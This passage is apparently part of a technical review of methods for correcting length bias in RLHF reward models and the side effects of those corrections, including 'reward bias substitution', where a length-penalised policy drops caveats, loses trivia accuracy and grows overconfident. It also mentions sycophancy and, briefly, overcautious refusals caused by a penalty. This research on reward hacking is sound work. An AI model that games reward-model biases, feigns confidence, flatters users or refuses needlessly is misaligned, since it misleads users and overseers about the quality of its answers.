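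GR³ penalizes length without estimating how biased the reward model is. An answer 50% longer than average must score about 12% higher than an average-length answer to earn the same reward. This penalty seems to have been small enough in these experiments, but when Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 1, answers became much shorter and most of the improvement over the original model disappeared.

### Separate scores for quality and length

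Chen and colleagues changed the reward model itself. Theirs has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, whose sum must predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Training also minimises

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards 1. A further term keeps the weights for the two outputs perpendicular. Once the reward model is ready, developers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

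On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. This small drop in accuracy is the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions.

| Accuracy on test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

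People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. Based on the table, the quality score ranked the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, nearly as often as the ordinary reward model (78%), even though the score's correlation with length was almost zero. This is possible because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

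Whenever average length was above 210 tokens, policies trained on the quality score scored higher than the alternatives at the same length, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm that has no critic. Eight college students also preferred these policies' answers when average lengths were similar. The students' instructions listed brevity as one of the criteria, so they were not neutral about wordiness.

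### Changing the training data

Developers can also balance the comparisons so that longer answers no longer win more often. The earlier results for RLCD showed that this may hardly reduce the correlation between reward and length. It can also do harm where length matters. Bu and colleagues tested both balanced data and two-output reward models. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Based on the opening example, we would expect this from any method that forces the correlation to zero.

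Singhal and colleagues halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, with no loss of accuracy, by adding comparisons between an answer to the right question and an answer to another question. If length is unrelated to relevance, the longer answer wins about half of these comparisons, so the reward model learns to use content without learning to penalize length. Lamparth and colleagues note that the formal guarantee for a later version of this method holds only under an assumed causal structure, in which an answer written for another prompt should always lose. A generic answer that suits both prompts would break that assumption.

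### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

The method estimates $b$ by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length. At each length, the fit uses answers of similar length, gives the closest ones the most weight and reduces the influence of outliers. Subtracting the curve from the original reward gives the corrected reward. The procedure takes about 30 seconds on a single processor for 300,000 answers.

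Subtracting a curve assumes that the data contain enough answers at every length, that the bias changes gradually with length, and that the average quality of answers does not depend on length. The opening example violates the third assumption, because the expected difference in quality between two answers is $0.5(L_1 - L_2)$. In that case, subtracting a curve overcorrects just as subtracting a line does.

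On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. It also improved length-controlled win rates when Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to label training data for policies. But the correction's strength is adjustable, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the best setting on RewardBench was about 1.4 times the fitted curve. One possible reason is that the better answers in that benchmark are often the shorter ones, in which case a correction that is too strong would score higher.

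### Removing a length direction from the activations

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues looked for length inside the reward model. They recorded its activations, the list of numbers from which it computes its score, for the concise and verbose correct maths answers described earlier. They then subtracted the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction $p$. For any new answer with activations $h$, they remove the part that lies along this direction before computing the score:

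$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Both versions answer the same question correctly, so the direction doesn't depend on longer answers being better or worse on average. This avoids the confounding in the opening example. But verbosity also dilutes the content, so the direction may represent more than length.

One of the five reward models, an older one based on DeBERTa, favoured verbose answers. It performed close to chance when comparing concise correct answers with wrong ones of ordinary length, so it was responding more to length than to correctness. Several newer models penalised verbose answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Removing the length direction reduced the gap between concise and verbose answers in both kinds of model, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

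The results outside these maths questions are mixed. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that this is not significantly worse, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 in the Skywork model that Li and colleagues used. It rose because the correction was learned from maths answers, where the Skywork model penalised verbosity too heavily.

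Length bias can reverse between tasks. That Skywork model penalised verbose maths answers, but its scores rose with length on general prompts, and GRPO training on it doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's chat answers. A correction fitted to one kind of question can therefore be wrong for another. For AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction from prompts of that type instead of reusing the one from maths.

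### Two corrections compared

Lamparth and colleagues compared removing a length direction with using Huang and colleagues' fitted curve. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model picked the best. The win rates compare the picks after correction with the picks before it, so 50% means no change.

| | DeBERTa | AllenAI | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen 8B | Skywork-Qwen 0.6B |
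|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with length within prompts, AlpacaEval** | | | | | |
| No correction | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Direction removed | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Curve subtracted | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| **Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval** | | | | | |
| Direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
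| Curve subtracted | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| **Accuracy of the chosen answer, maths** | | | | | |
| No correction | 32.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Direction removed | 36.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| Curve subtracted | 32.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 66.2% |

Across all AlpacaEval answers, subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. The curve was fitted across all prompts, so subtracting it also removed differences that arise because some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards. Best-of-64 selection and GRPO both depend only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

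Removing the direction did better on most measures, but the gains were small. Average accuracy in maths rose by 0.7 points, almost entirely because of the old DeBERTa model. For the AllenAI model, both corrections made the chosen answers worse on AlpacaEval. The two 2026 studies share some researchers, so this comparison comes partly from the developers of one of the methods. It used a single standard setting for the fitted curve, whereas a user might have tuned that setting for each reward model.

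### When a penalty changes something else

A length correction can shorten answers and still do harm if it changes another feature of them. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. To test for it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on the same Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, then tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA). They also had the model give a probability that each of its trivia answers was right.

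| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The model's confidence also became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general.

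Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found some support for this when they put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers and the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Under a length penalty, a policy that drops its caveats could therefore gain reward both for writing less and for sounding more confident.

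The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence that pressure shifted towards confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because the model was wrong more often while its confidence stayed high. Dropping caveats doesn't by itself explain why the model would get more trivia questions wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence than before, or whether the policy refused more questions. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the stronger penalty was wide, from 29% to 52%, and the effects of the weaker penalty were uncertain.

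The experiment also used only one policy and one reward model, with a limit of 256 tokens during training. That limit left answers little room to grow, which may be why length barely changed without a penalty. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a similar penalty led to overcautious refusals instead of overconfidence, though the refusals were shown only through examples. Side effects may therefore depend on the models involved.

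### Why scores on fixed answers are not enough

Reward-model benchmarks usually score a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the *audit distribution*. They prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the exact quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof describes each answer by its length $y_1$, confidence $y_2$ and quality $y_3$. Only quality matters, but the reward model scores $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$. In the audit set the three features are independent, so removing length leaves $y_2 + y_3$. A developer then trains a policy on this corrected reward. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, training on a reward $c^\top y$ moves the average answer by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence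 by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{13}$ are the covariances of length with confidence and with quality.

The table gives four starting policies, using $\beta = 1$ and features with a variance of 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
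| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit set, so every benchmark score is the same. The outcomes differ because the starting policies differ. If a policy's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length also removes some of the reward for quality.

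Confidence falls in the substitution row. This doesn't weaken the proof, because Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even one that a developer might welcome. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, as it must for their explanation of the GRPO experiment to hold.

The normal distributions and linear rewards simplify the calculation but are not essential, and a version with a curved reward produced the same outcomes. The assumption that the audit set does not come from the starting policy matters more. If the answers do come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what the trained policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

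The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often they do. They can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained policies on ten reward models of varying quality. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 when policies picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after PPO. The theorem also doesn't apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval, which scores the policy's own answers. That benchmark can detect a fall in quality, but it doesn't show whether confidence or another feature has changed.

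A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring quality and the other features on policies trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which classify outcomes by how quality and those features change. The theorem also assumes that the developer can measure true quality and knows which features are irrelevant. In practice, developers need a substitute for true quality, such as accuracy on trivia questions.

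### Measuring the trained policy's answers

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for the methods of Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues comes from the comparison above. Another 12 reported that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not report enough about other features to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers improved. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. The survey therefore shows that there is little evidence on whether most corrections cause side effects.

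Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by briefly training a policy on it, or by using it to pick the best of several answers. Developers should do this with at least two starting policies from different model families, and compare the answers with those from the uncorrected reward. They should measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy matters here because it can be related to length. Among 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

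Another recommendation is to report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction. In the opening example, subtracting the line reduces it from 1.32 to 0.87. With the same $\beta$, this smaller spread would keep a policy trained on the corrected reward closer to its starting point, which could be mistaken for an effect of removing length.

If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If one beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they conclude that it removed useful information. The opening example shows how this test can mislead. Subtracting $0.5L$ instead of $L$ leaves exactly $q$, the ideal reward. But if quality and length follow a joint normal distribution, training with the same $\beta$ raises average quality by $1.25/\beta$ with no correction, $1/\beta$ with the ideal one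 and $0.75/\beta$ with the full one. The uncorrected reward appears best because it moves the policy further and because, under this assumption, longer answers stay better however long they become.

Comparing policies at the same distance from the starting point, measured by the usual RLHF penalty, ranks the rewards correctly. The gain in quality is then proportional to each reward's correlation with $q$, which is 1 with the ideal correction, 0.94 with no correction and 0.87 with the full correction.
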